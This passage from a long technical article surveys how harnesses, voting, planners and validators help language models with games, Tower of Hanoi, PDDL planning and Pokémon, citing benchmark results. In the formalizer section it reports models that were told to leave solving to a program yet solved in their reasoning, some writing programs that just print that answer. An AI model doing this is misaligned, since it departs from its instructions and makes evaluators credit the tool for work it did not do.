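In card games, the search also has to guess the cards the player can't see. In a poker game with only a jack, a queen and a king, a player who holds the king knows that the opponent has one of the other two. The search repeatedly picks one of those two cards and plays out a game, then pools the results, because the player has to choose one move for both cases.

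Lehrach and colleagues had the model write a function that generates these guesses. The function takes everything a player has observed and returns a complete history that could have produced those observations, including the deal and the other players' hidden actions. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) calls this function `resample_history`. To test it, the harness replays the invented history in the simulator and checks that the player would have made the same observations. Passing this test shows that the guessed cards are possible, but the function may still guess some hands too often.

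The researchers tried two training conditions. With an "open deck", the recorded games revealed all the cards, although players never saw them all during matches. With a "closed deck", the records contained only one player's view, so the tests could not compare the simulator's hidden states with the true ones. Switching from the open to the closed deck lowered the guessing function's accuracy on new games from 100% to 67% in a bargaining game, but only from 100% to 97% in Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker.

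Lehrach and colleagues' method failed on gin rummy, whose scoring has several stages. After 500 model calls, the open-deck simulator predicted only about 75% of new steps correctly, and the agent forfeited 94% of its matches against the search that used the true rules. Gin rummy still counts among the nine of ten games in which their agent matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Gemini forfeited almost every match first.

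### Rules that random games rarely reach

A simulator can pass all its tests and still omit a rule that matters. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) added a tiebreak to a small board game that gives the win to the player with more material if the game reaches its move limit. The tiebreak decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent search programs. A simulator without it could score perfectly on a test of random games. In 4,800 matches, an agent using such a simulator scored 40.4%, compared with 49.5% for an agent with the full rules.

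If a rule comes up in a share r of random games, the probability that it comes up in none of N such games is (1 − r)ᴺ. For r = 0.025, that probability is 88% for five games, the number Lehrach and colleagues used in their experiments, and 8% for a hundred. They also gave their model the written rules, which reduces the risk of missing one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models could translate stated rules into code, but when Aguilar Martín left the tiebreak out of the written rules, they never inferred it from examples, even examples chosen to show it.

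The choice of test games can matter more than their number. In another of Aguilar Martín's games, a deliberately faulty function for guessing hidden states passed all 8,156 checks based on random games and then lost every match. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with one played by a competent planner exposed the fault.

Tasks outside games often have no referee to label each action as legal. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes agents that revise their own harnesses for software and computer tasks. The agent looks for patterns in its failures, proposes small changes and keeps those that pass tests on earlier tasks. The share of tasks solved rose in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, including on tasks held back from the revision process. Unlike a legal-move rate, this share would fall if a harness blocked useful actions.

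## The Tower of Hanoi: a million moves with the state passed along

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The discs start on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom, and the player must move the whole stack to the third. The player moves one disc at a time, always from the top of a peg, and may never place a disc on a smaller one. No rule depends on earlier moves, so the current position is the complete state. A short program can solve the puzzle, but researchers use it to test whether a language model can carry out a long procedure itself.

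The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Before the largest disc can move, all the others have to be on the spare peg, and afterwards they all have to move again to join it. So if n − 1 discs take T moves, n discs take 2T + 1. Ten discs take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575. The solution for three discs takes seven (disc 1 is the smallest):

| Move | Disc | From → to | Peg A | Peg B | Peg C |
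|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 3 2 1 | | |
| 1 | 1 | A → C | 3 2 | | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | A → B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | C → B | 3 | 2 1 | |
| 4 | 3 | A → C | | 2 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | B → A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | B → C | 1 | | 3 2 |
| 7 | 1 | A → C | | | 3 2 1 |

### Finding the next move

Disc 1 moves on every other turn, because moving it twice in a row would waste a move. It always cycles through the pegs in the same order, A to C to B if the number of discs is odd and A to B to C if it is even. On the other turns, only one legal move doesn't involve disc 1. The smaller of the top discs on the other two pegs moves onto the larger. If one of those pegs is empty, the top disc on the other moves there.

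A solver who knows the previous move therefore needs very little reasoning to find the next one. If disc 1 moved last, the next move is the only legal move of another disc. Otherwise, disc 1 moves one peg along its cycle.

The position alone also determines the next move, because the shortest solution never visits a position twice. The direct way to find the move is to go through the discs from largest to smallest. After move 4 in the table, disc 3 is already on C, its destination. Disc 2 has to move from B to C, but disc 1 is on top of it, so the next move takes disc 1 from B to A. With twenty discs, this calculation has twenty steps. A shortcut uses odd and even disc numbers, but a solver would have to know it.

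A note of the previous move is a memory flag, like the castling field in FEN, but it only saves a calculation, whereas the castling field supplies a fact that the board doesn't show. The full calculation leads to the goal from any position, while the simple rule that relies on the note generally works only on the shortest path, so a solver who strays from that path can't recover by following the rule.

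### Writing the whole solution at once

In the Apple study *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had to write the complete list of moves in one response, without tools, and most could use up to 64,000 tokens. They collected 25 responses for each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. Any legal solution counted, even if it wasn't the shortest.

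Claude with reasoning solved the five-disc puzzle almost every time. The reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight discs. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disc puzzles and none with nine. A small, constant error rate would produce a similarly sharp drop, since a model that gets 99.3% of its moves right would solve eight discs about 17% of the time and nine discs about 3%. But a constant error rate doesn't explain why Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve discs and got past move 100 with ten.

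*BeyondBench* (2025), a set of reasoning tests, includes an example of such a failure. At move 23 of a seven-disc puzzle, a small model, Qwen3-4B, tried to put disc 5 on disc 3. It continued with invalid moves and reported at move 63 that all the discs had arrived, although the shortest solution takes 127 moves. The prompt contained the starting position and the rules, so this was a derivation failure.

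Shojaee and colleagues then added a solution algorithm to the prompt, and the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers concluded that the models have trouble carrying out steps as well as finding them. That is a reasonable conclusion for the Tower of Hanoi. The algorithm was recursive. It moved the smaller discs aside, moved the largest, then moved the smaller discs on top of it. A model that follows it still has to keep track of the discs and of every unfinished part of the procedure.

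The same test on Checker Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap sides along a row, is weaker evidence. The supplied algorithm was a trial-and-error search, so the model still had to find the solution.

### Output limits, impossible crossings and programs

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, blames the design of the tests. One objection is that long solutions approach the limit on response length. At about 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for twelve discs but not thirteen. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed well before that, but suggests that they chose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

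This objection fails at the puzzle sizes where accuracy collapsed. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move in an eight-disc solution typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. A model that makes an illegal move that early has done more than cut its answer short. The objection does apply to the largest puzzles, and the revised paper omits results for more than twelve discs.

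Lawsen is right about River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The original tests included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which are impossible, so models should not have been marked wrong on them. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication, gives the general condition that a boat for k people can carry at most 2k − 1 pairs across, unless k is at least 4. The revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Its main result still holds, because models mostly failed from three pairs on, and the three-pair puzzle takes eleven crossings to solve.

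Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with fifteen discs. Accuracy was very high, though there were few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, and that running one wouldn't test whether a model can follow the steps itself. The result shows that the models could produce a correct method, which may be why supplying one didn't help them. But the computer running the program keeps track of the discs, so the finding that models can't reliably do this over hundreds of moves still stands.

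### Showing the position after every move

If models struggle only because they lose track of the discs, a harness that displays the discs should solve the problem. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 a tool that moved one disc at a time. The tool blocked illegal moves and returned the new position, and every prompt included the full move history.

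The models failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They went round in loops, often repeating the same moves when they returned to an earlier position. The harness supplied the state and prevented illegal moves, so the models were choosing badly among legal moves. Writing a full solution may have been easier because the models could recite sequences from their training data. However, Su and colleagues ran each test only once, and used the tool only with models that weren't in reasoning mode.

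Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. Accuracy still dropped abruptly as the puzzles grew, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help. OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models.

### One call per move

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with twenty discs using gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning. Their system, MAKER, makes at least three separate calls for each of the 1,048,575 moves. Each prompt contains:

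- the rules, with a three-disc example
- the strategy, which is to move disc 1 one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it alone
- the previous move
- the current position, as three lists of disc numbers.

The model returns its move and the resulting position. At step 950,202, for example, disc 2 had just been moved. The model moved disc 1 from the first peg to the second, then wrote out all three pegs with disc 1 in its new place. The harness puts the accepted move and position into the next prompt.

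MAKER therefore relies on the model's own account of the position, so a misplaced disc in an accepted answer would carry over into every later call.

The harness rejects any response that exceeds 750 tokens or isn't in the required format. The three lists must together contain each number from 1 to 20 exactly once, so an answer that loses a disc is rejected. The harness doesn't check whether the move is legal or whether the discs are in order of size.

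Meyerson and colleagues discard malformed answers instead of repairing them because they think bad formatting is a sign of confused reasoning. Long answers are also a warning sign, since responses of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one of the longest, the model treated disc 2 as free to move although disc 1 lay on top of it. It therefore found three legal moves where there should have been only one under the strategy, and went back and forth until it ran out of tokens.

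### What the harness leaves to the model

The million-move run is a result for the whole system, not for the model alone, because the model had little left to decide. Meyerson and colleagues had divided the task into single moves and supplied the strategy, including the clockwise direction, which is correct only for an even number of discs. The model had to check whether disc 1 had just moved, find the next move and copy the position with one change. The researchers did this to test execution separately from planning.

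The *LEAD* study of long puzzles helps separate the effect of dividing the task from that of supplying the strategy. All its prompts contained the strategy, and one call per move generally worked better than asking for the whole solution at once. Its Tower of Hanoi prompts included a step number instead of the previous move. Disc 1 moves next if the number of completed moves is even, so the step number serves as the same memory flag. Neither study tested the model without the flag, so the number of errors it prevents is unknown.

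A harness can also pass along the unfinished parts of the recursive algorithm instead of the positions of the discs. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) describes a procedure in which each prompt contains a single instruction, such as moving a stack of two discs from one peg to another. The model either breaks the instruction into smaller ones, which are added to a stored list, or outputs a move, and it doesn't need the disc positions to do either.

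### Voting until one answer leads by k

Even an error rate of one in a thousand would mean about a thousand wrong moves over a million moves. MAKER therefore samples several answers for each move and accepts one once it has k more votes than any other. Answers count as the same only if they match exactly.

To see how well this works, suppose that each call gives the correct answer with probability p and one particular wrong answer with probability 1 − p, independently of the other calls. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k correct ones, so its probability is pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Reversing every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. The correct outcome is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image, whatever w is, so the same ratio holds for the total chances of a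 correct and a wrong decision. Those chances add up to 1, which gives

P(correct decision) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 decisions. The chance that all 1,048,575 decisions are correct is the chance that a single decision is correct, raised to the power of 1,048,575.

| Correct answers per call | Whole run, k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
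| 90% | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 99% | about 0 | 34% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When p is 0.99, raising the required lead k from 3 to 4 increases the chance of a perfect run from 34% to 99%. It takes about a third more calls, because the average number of votes per decision rises from about 3.1 to 4.1. Each further increase of 1 in k allows a run about 99 times as long at the same reliability. In practice, wrong votes may be split among several answers, which makes it harder for any of them to win.

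Voting works best when each answer is short, because two answers with many moves would rarely agree on all of them. Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula implies that, with p = 0.99 per move, asking for 100 moves per call would multiply the total cost by about 2.7, and asking for 1,000 by about 23,000.

Before the full run, the researchers estimated each model's error rate on a sample of moves and calculated the cost of a 95% chance of success. Of the proprietary models, o3-mini made the fewest errors, but gpt-4.1-mini was much cheaper overall and needed only k = 3. The run finished with every move correct.

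### When the votes share a mistake

The formula assumes that every step is equally difficult and that repeated calls fail independently. If the model were right only 60% of the time on just one step, a vote with k = 3 would get that step right 77% of the time, so the whole run could succeed at most 77% of the time. If the model were right only 40% of the time, the vote would get the step right 23% of the time, and a larger k would lower that rate further.

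In two test runs on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times, which Meyerson and colleagues found somewhat reassuring. But error rates were so low that there were few errors to compare. In the full run, they counted the steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced at most one or two such steps. There were many more when the harness accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, and discarding both kinds reduced the number.

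Step 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other. The correct move was disc 2 onto disc 13, but two wrong answers kept getting votes. In the published examples of both, the model read the third peg's list from the wrong end, mistook disc 14 at the bottom for the top disc, and moved disc 13 onto that peg. One answer placed disc 13 underneath disc 14, and the other placed it on top of disc 2. Both positions passed the format check because they contained all twenty discs, but both broke the size rule. A simple rule checker would have rejected them and settled the step much sooner.

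In the Tower of Hanoi, such steps are rare. *LEAD* measured OpenAI's o4-mini on every step of puzzles with up to twelve discs and found no step with an error rate above 8%. But in Checker Jumping, error rates exceeded 50% on a few steps of the larger puzzles. With one call per move and a required lead of three votes, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with eleven checkers a side and 16% with twelve.

The method that gives LEAD its name handles these steps better. When the votes on a move disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the harness counts what these predictions imply for the disputed move. This raised the success rate with twelve checkers a side from 16% to 56%, but used more than four times as many tokens.

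A format check might work as well and take less compute. On the hardest steps, o4-mini mostly erred by dropping one checker from a long row of identical ones, which made the board too short. MAKER's format check would catch the equivalent mistake with discs, but the voting system in the *LEAD* comparison didn't include such a check.

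## Planning problems handed to a planning program

MAKER solved the Tower of Hanoi with a strategy that its designers had put in the prompt. In automated planning, a program called a planner has to find the strategy itself from a description of the possible actions, the starting situation and the goal. A planner is an engine, like a chess engine, but the same planner can work out how to stack blocks, route parcels or run a lift, as long as someone describes the problem in a language it can read.

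### Three blocks in PDDL

Most planners read the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which splits a problem into two files. The domain file lists the actions and the kinds of facts. The problem file lists the objects, the goal and the facts that are true at the start.

Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The starting facts are `(on c a)`, `(on-table a)`, `(on-table b)`, `(clear c)`, `(clear b)` and `(arm-empty)`. The goal is `(and (on a b) (on b c))`. One of the four actions lets a robot arm pick up a block from the table:

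```
(:action pickup
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (on-table ?x) (arm-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (not (clear ?x))
               (not (on-table ?x)) (not (arm-empty))))
```

An action's preconditions are the facts that must be true before it can be taken, and its effects are the facts it makes true or false. All other facts stay the same. The list of true facts is the complete state, so a planner doesn't need the move history.

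| Step | Action | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(unstack c a)` | C on A, C clear, arm empty | Arm holds C, A is clear |
| 2 | `(putdown c)` | Arm holds C | C on the table |
| 3 | `(pickup b)` | B clear and on the table, arm empty | Arm holds B |
| 4 | `(stack b c)` | Arm holds B, C clear | B on C |
| 5 | `(pickup a)` | A clear and on the table, arm empty | Arm holds A |
| 6 | `(stack a b)` | Arm holds A, B clear | A on B on C |

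The two parts of the goal interfere with each other. A solver that puts A on B first has to take A off again to move B, and one that puts B on C first buries A under both.

A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, meaning that each action's preconditions hold when it is executed and the goal is true at the end. It is complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Most classical planners are both, and some also guarantee the shortest plan. But completeness assumes unlimited time and memory. As Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) note in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, classical planning is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a method for such problems that is fast in every case. Checking a finished plan is much easier. A validator such as VAL goes through the actions once, checking their preconditions, and then checks the goal.

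### The model translates and the planner solves

In *LLM+P*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 only as a translator. A human expert wrote the domain file. GPT-4 received a problem in English and one example of a description with its PDDL version, then wrote the problem file. The planner Fast Downward searched for a plan for up to 200 seconds, and GPT-4 translated the plan back into English.

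The researchers compared this system with GPT-4 planning alone on 20 tasks in each of seven domains. These are the shares of tasks with a correct plan of any length:

| Domain | GPT-4 alone | LLM+P |
|---|---|---|
| Barman (mixing cocktails) | 0% | 100% |
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 30% | 90% |
| Floortile (painting floor patterns) | 0% | 0% |
| Grippers (carrying objects between rooms) | 50% | 100% |
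| Storage (moving crates with hoists) | 25% | 85% |
| Termes (building structures from blocks) | 0% | 20% |
| Tyreworld (changing flat tyres) | 15% | 90% |

GPT-4 solved 24 of the 140 tasks alone and 97 with the planner. Most of the plans it wrote alone ignored preconditions, the conditions that must hold before a move is allowed. In one, it put a block on top of another that it had covered two moves earlier. The prompt contained the whole starting position, so the model had failed to work out where the blocks were after its own moves. The planner prevented such errors by keeping track of the blocks itself.

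Translation also needed help. Without the example in the prompt, LLM+P solved nothing in any domain.

### The model proposes and a checker replies

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, think a language model should do more than translate. In their design, the model proposes a complete plan and a set of checkers examines it. If a checker finds an error, the harness adds the criticism to the next prompt and the model tries again. The criticism can be a simple rejection, one error or a list of all the errors. The loop ends when every checker responsible for correctness accepts the plan, or when it reaches the maximum number of rounds.

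A returned plan is therefore as reliable as the checkers, however poor the model's guesses are. But the system can only find plans that the model eventually proposes. It is more flexible than LLM+P because designers can combine separate checkers for budgets, schedules and safety rules that no single planner handles. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a planner may use orders of magnitude fewer resources on problems it can solve.

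With VAL as the checker, models of the GPT-4 generation solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70% of problems in Logistics, a parcel-delivery domain. GPT-4 alone solved about 34% of Blocksworld problems in a standard test. If each attempt had an independent 34% chance of success, 15 attempts would solve more than 99% of problems, so the model must have repeatedly failed on some problems despite the feedback. In a version of Blocksworld with disguised names, the same method solved only about 10%, because the model rarely proposed anything close to a valid plan. In a travel-planning test, ten rounds of feedback raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate from 0.7% to only around 4%.

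The checker has to be a reliable program, not the model itself. GPT-4 did worse on a map-colouring type of problem when it criticised its own solutions, because it passed over correct answers. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026), a second call to the same model reviewed every action. GPT-4o solved 35% of the tasks with this reviewer and 40% without it.

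### A valid plan for the wrong problem

A planner solves the problem in its files, which may not be the one the user described. Suppose a model writes the domain file for the three blocks and leaves `(clear ?x)` out of the preconditions of `pickup`. The arm can then pull a block out from under others, and the shortest plan has four actions instead of six:

1. `(pickup b)`
2. `(stack b c)`
3. `(pickup a)`
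4. `(stack a b)`

In the third step, the arm takes A from beneath C and B, and in the fourth it puts A on top of them. According to the recorded facts, A is now on B, B is on C and C is still on A. No real arm could build this circular tower, but the plan meets the goal and every listed precondition held. VAL would also accept the plan if it read the same file, so LLM-Modulo has the same weakness.

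Other translation errors are less dangerous because they keep the planner from finding a plan, which reveals that something is wrong. In an early attempt at a five-block problem, GPT-4 invented a fact called `(empty)` and left out that the bottom block was on the table. Either error would have had this effect. Most of LLM+P's failures were of this kind. In Floortile, for example, GPT-4 left out which tiles were next to each other, so the robots couldn't move.

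The difference arises because actions and goals in basic PDDL can only require facts to be true, never false, so extra facts can't invalidate a plan. If the translator omits a true starting fact, the planner may find no plan, but any plan it does find also works in the real situation. If the translator omits a precondition or part of the goal, all the correct plans still count as valid, but so do some wrong ones.

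*Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes a whole domain file and VAL runs known correct plans against it. A failed plan exposes a missing effect or an excessive precondition, but correct plans can't reveal a dropped precondition. The six-action plan for the three blocks, for example, passes in both the faulty domain and the correct one. The tests therefore also need plans that should fail.

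### How accurate translation has become

*Planetarium* (2024) tests translation into PDDL by checking whether a model's problem file means the same thing as a correct one. Of GPT-4o's files, 94.4% looked valid but only 24.8% were correct.

Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave newer models about 60 Planetarium problems with the correct domain file. The models could revise their answer twice after feedback from a parser, a planner, VAL and a critic model.

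| Model | Planner found a valid plan | Same meaning as the correct file |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with an example | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93% |
| GPT-5.5, with an example | 100% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with an example | 100% | 100% |

The strongest models had almost closed the gap by 2026, at least in three well-known domains with fairly formal descriptions. A model that answers 60 out of 60 problems correctly could still have a true error rate of nearly 5%. Informal language is harder to translate. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo and Chrpa, 2026) tested six models on goals that video game testers had written in their own words. All six translated more than 92% correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. Some of the failures came from ambiguous wording.

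The results are less certain for problems with durations and quantities. Rosa and colleagues' pipeline accepted at least 93% of the files that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for such problems, but at most 25% matched the reference file exactly. A file can differ from the reference and still be right, and the researchers had no test for these domains of whether two files mean the same thing.

Outside a benchmark there is no reference file, so a person or a model has to judge whether the translation matches the request. Models have been poor at this. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of their critic's verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. In *Text2World* (2025), a model looked for errors in domain files, such as an action that unlocks a door without a key, and was right 55% of the time, close to chance.

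### Translators that solve the problem first

A reasoning model may also try to solve the problem itself before it writes the planner's input file. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 attempts by three open-weight models to turn scheduling problems, logic puzzles and Blocksworld tasks into programs. In 85% of cases, the model tried out solutions in its written reasoning, although the prompt had told it to leave the solving to the program.

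Usually this only wasted effort, because the program then searched for the answer again. But 9% of the programs that ran took at least part of the answer from the reasoning, and some just printed it. When the answer in the reasoning was wrong, all 19 programs that used it were wrong too, while 32% of the programs that searched independently were right. When the answer was right, testing the output couldn't distinguish the two kinds of program, so a score for "model plus solver" may partly measure the model alone.

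Solving the problem took up the smallest share of the reasoning for Blocksworld in PDDL, at 4% on average. Across the tests, replacing the problem's values with placeholders until the program ran reduced solving during the reasoning by 97%, with no loss of accuracy.

### Planning without a planner

PlanBench, a test suite built on competition planning domains, shows how quickly unaided models improved. Its main set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. A second version replaces the names of the actions and facts with misleading words, and a third uses random strings. The renaming doesn't affect a planner, which never uses the meaning of a name. Valmeekam and colleagues tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, in 2024.

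| Problems | Best earlier model | o1-preview | Fast Downward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 62.6% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Misleading names | 4.3% | 52.8% | 100% |
| Random strings | 0% | 37.3% | 100% |

o1-preview's success rate fell to 23.6% on 110 larger problems with ordinary names, which needed at least 20 steps. On the small problems, o1-preview took an average of 40 seconds each, compared with 0.12 seconds for Fast Downward.

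Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they have since extended with 2026 models. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models received the PDDL files and had one attempt without tools. The planners had 30 minutes per task, and VAL checked the models' plans.

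| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised four of the domains despite the random strings, so memory may have helped it there. But in the four it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks than with ordinary names, so recall of familiar puzzles can't explain its results there.

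Gemini's lead of 11 tasks over the best planner is small, and the gap varies widely between domains. Gemini solved 44 of 45 sandwich-making tasks, while the best planner in that domain solved 31. It solved only 16 planetary-rover tasks, while the best planner there solved 34. Choosing the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, more than Gemini did. Including Gemini in that choice would have raised the total to 282. These totals depend on choosing after seeing the results, but they suggest that models and planners fail on different problems.

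In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) found Blocksworld problems on which a model clearly outdid general planners. Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for towers of more than 100 blocks. LAMA had difficulty at about 25, and a planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of the problems within 60 seconds. However, these problems can be solved by a simple method, digging out each block in turn and stacking it. When the researchers buried two needed blocks in each starting tower, Gemini still solved about 58% of the problems, but the share it solved with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%.

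### Whether planners are still needed

Many single problems no longer seem to require a separate planning program. If a strong model can produce a valid plan of several hundred steps, a user who needs one workable plan gains little from a separate search program. Planning directly from a description in words also avoids the risk of an unnoticed error in translating the problem for the program.

The evidence for that last use is weaker, though, because Corrêa and colleagues and Bohnet and colleagues gave their models finished PDDL files. Anyone who has those files can easily run a planner on them. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues described the tasks in words, but they tested only older models without reasoning training. The best, GPT-4o, solved 78% of the tasks when it wrote the whole plan at once and 40% when it acted step by step. An illegal action ended the run. The agents could query the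 current state at any time, but across all models they did so before only 7% of their actions.

Smaller models still benefit from a symbolic component. In *EvoPlan* (2026), a language model planning directly solved no Blocksworld problems with disguised names, while a hybrid system built on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B solved 74–79% of them.

The case for planners is that a sound planner returns no plan when it fails, whereas a language model can return an invalid one. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and without the validator VAL, a user couldn't have told its invalid plans from the valid ones. But using a validator to reject a model's invalid plans gives the same guarantee as a sound planner, so ensuring that a plan is valid requires a validator and a correct domain file, but not a planner.

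A complete planner can show that no plan exists if it has time to exhaust the possibilities, which a validator can't do. This matters in network security, for example, where an analyst may want proof that no sequence of steps lets an attacker in. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 impossible Blocksworld problems, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote full plans for 54. The models tested by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recognised 9% of the impossible problems they were given. Corrêa and colleagues' test counts only valid plans, so it doesn't show whether newer models are better at recognising impossible problems.

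Planners also need far fewer computing resources. Those in Corrêa and colleagues' test used one processor core and 8 GiB of memory, and typically finished within seconds when they succeeded, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. A time limit caps how much computation a planner uses but doesn't guarantee a solution. Even the best planner left 126 tasks unsolved after 30 minutes on each.

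If a model writes a program instead of a plan, the program can be reused on many problems without running the model for each one. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had models write Python programs that choose actions for any problem in a given domain, similar to the game-playing code from AutoHarness. The programs are provably sound relative to the domain file, and they solved more competition problems than planners did within the same time and memory limits.

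## Pokémon: maps and notes over hundreds of hours

Unlike a planner's input file, which lists every relevant fact, a video game shows the player only a small part of its world at a time. In the Pokémon role-playing games, the player explores towns, routes and caves, catches creatures and uses them in battles. The player must defeat eight gym leaders, each of whom awards a badge, before facing a final champion. Pokémon Red and Blue, from the 1990s, are almost identical, and FireRed is a 2004 remake of Red. Since early 2025, developers have had language models play these games, often live on the streaming site Twitch.

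### What the screen leaves out

The Game Boy screen shows an area ten squares wide and nine high. A screenshot leaves out the rest of the map, the player's progress through the story, which paths they have explored and what they tried an hour ago. The rules don't depend on past attempts, so these aren't part of the game's state, but a player with no record of them will keep walking into the same dead ends. The player may not even notice bumping into a tree. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* reports that Claude couldn't hear the character hit an obstacle and had to work out its position again after every move.

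The history is also far too long for the context. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts more than a million tokens, but once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the model tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans, according to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Its harness replaced the recent messages with a summary roughly every 100 actions. Gemini's first complete game took more than 100,000 actions, or about a thousand summaries at that rate.

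### The harnesses for Claude and Gemini

David Hershey of Anthropic ran Claude Plays Pokémon, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet played Pokémon Red. Joel Zhang, a developer with no connection to Google, ran Gemini Plays Pokémon, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue. Both harnesses paused the game while the model chose its next button presses. The table draws on Zhang's description, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), a comparison of harnesses in *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026), and viewers' accounts.

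| Component | Claude's harness | Gemini's harness | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data read from the game's memory | Location, walkable squares, condition of the team | Position, condition of the team, map details, labels for special squares | Missing facts, and facts the model couldn't read from the picture |
| Marks on the screenshot | Coordinates, with colours for open and blocked squares | Coordinate grid | Help with reading the picture |
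| Map of explored ground | None | Text map that filled in as the character explored | Missing facts |
| Pathfinding | Program that walked to a chosen square on the screen | Second copy of Gemini that planned a route | Reasoning |
| Long-term record | Summaries and a knowledge base that Claude edited | Summaries | Facts as the model understood them |
| Critic | Second copy of Claude that helped maintain the knowledge base | Second copy of Gemini that reviewed play every 25 turns | Reasoning |

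Data from the game's memory helped with two deficits. One is missing context, because the screen shows only part of the map. The other is derivation failure. Trees that the character can cut down look slightly different from other trees on the screen, but a model can overlook the difference. Zhang's harness found these trees in the game's memory and labelled them in the text. Claude's harness didn't, and Claude couldn't tell them apart from other trees. It got stuck where it had to cut one down to continue.

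Gemini hardly used the pictures. When Zhang removed every image from the context for part of the game, Gemini played about as well as before. Its run is therefore weak evidence of whether it could have played from the screen.

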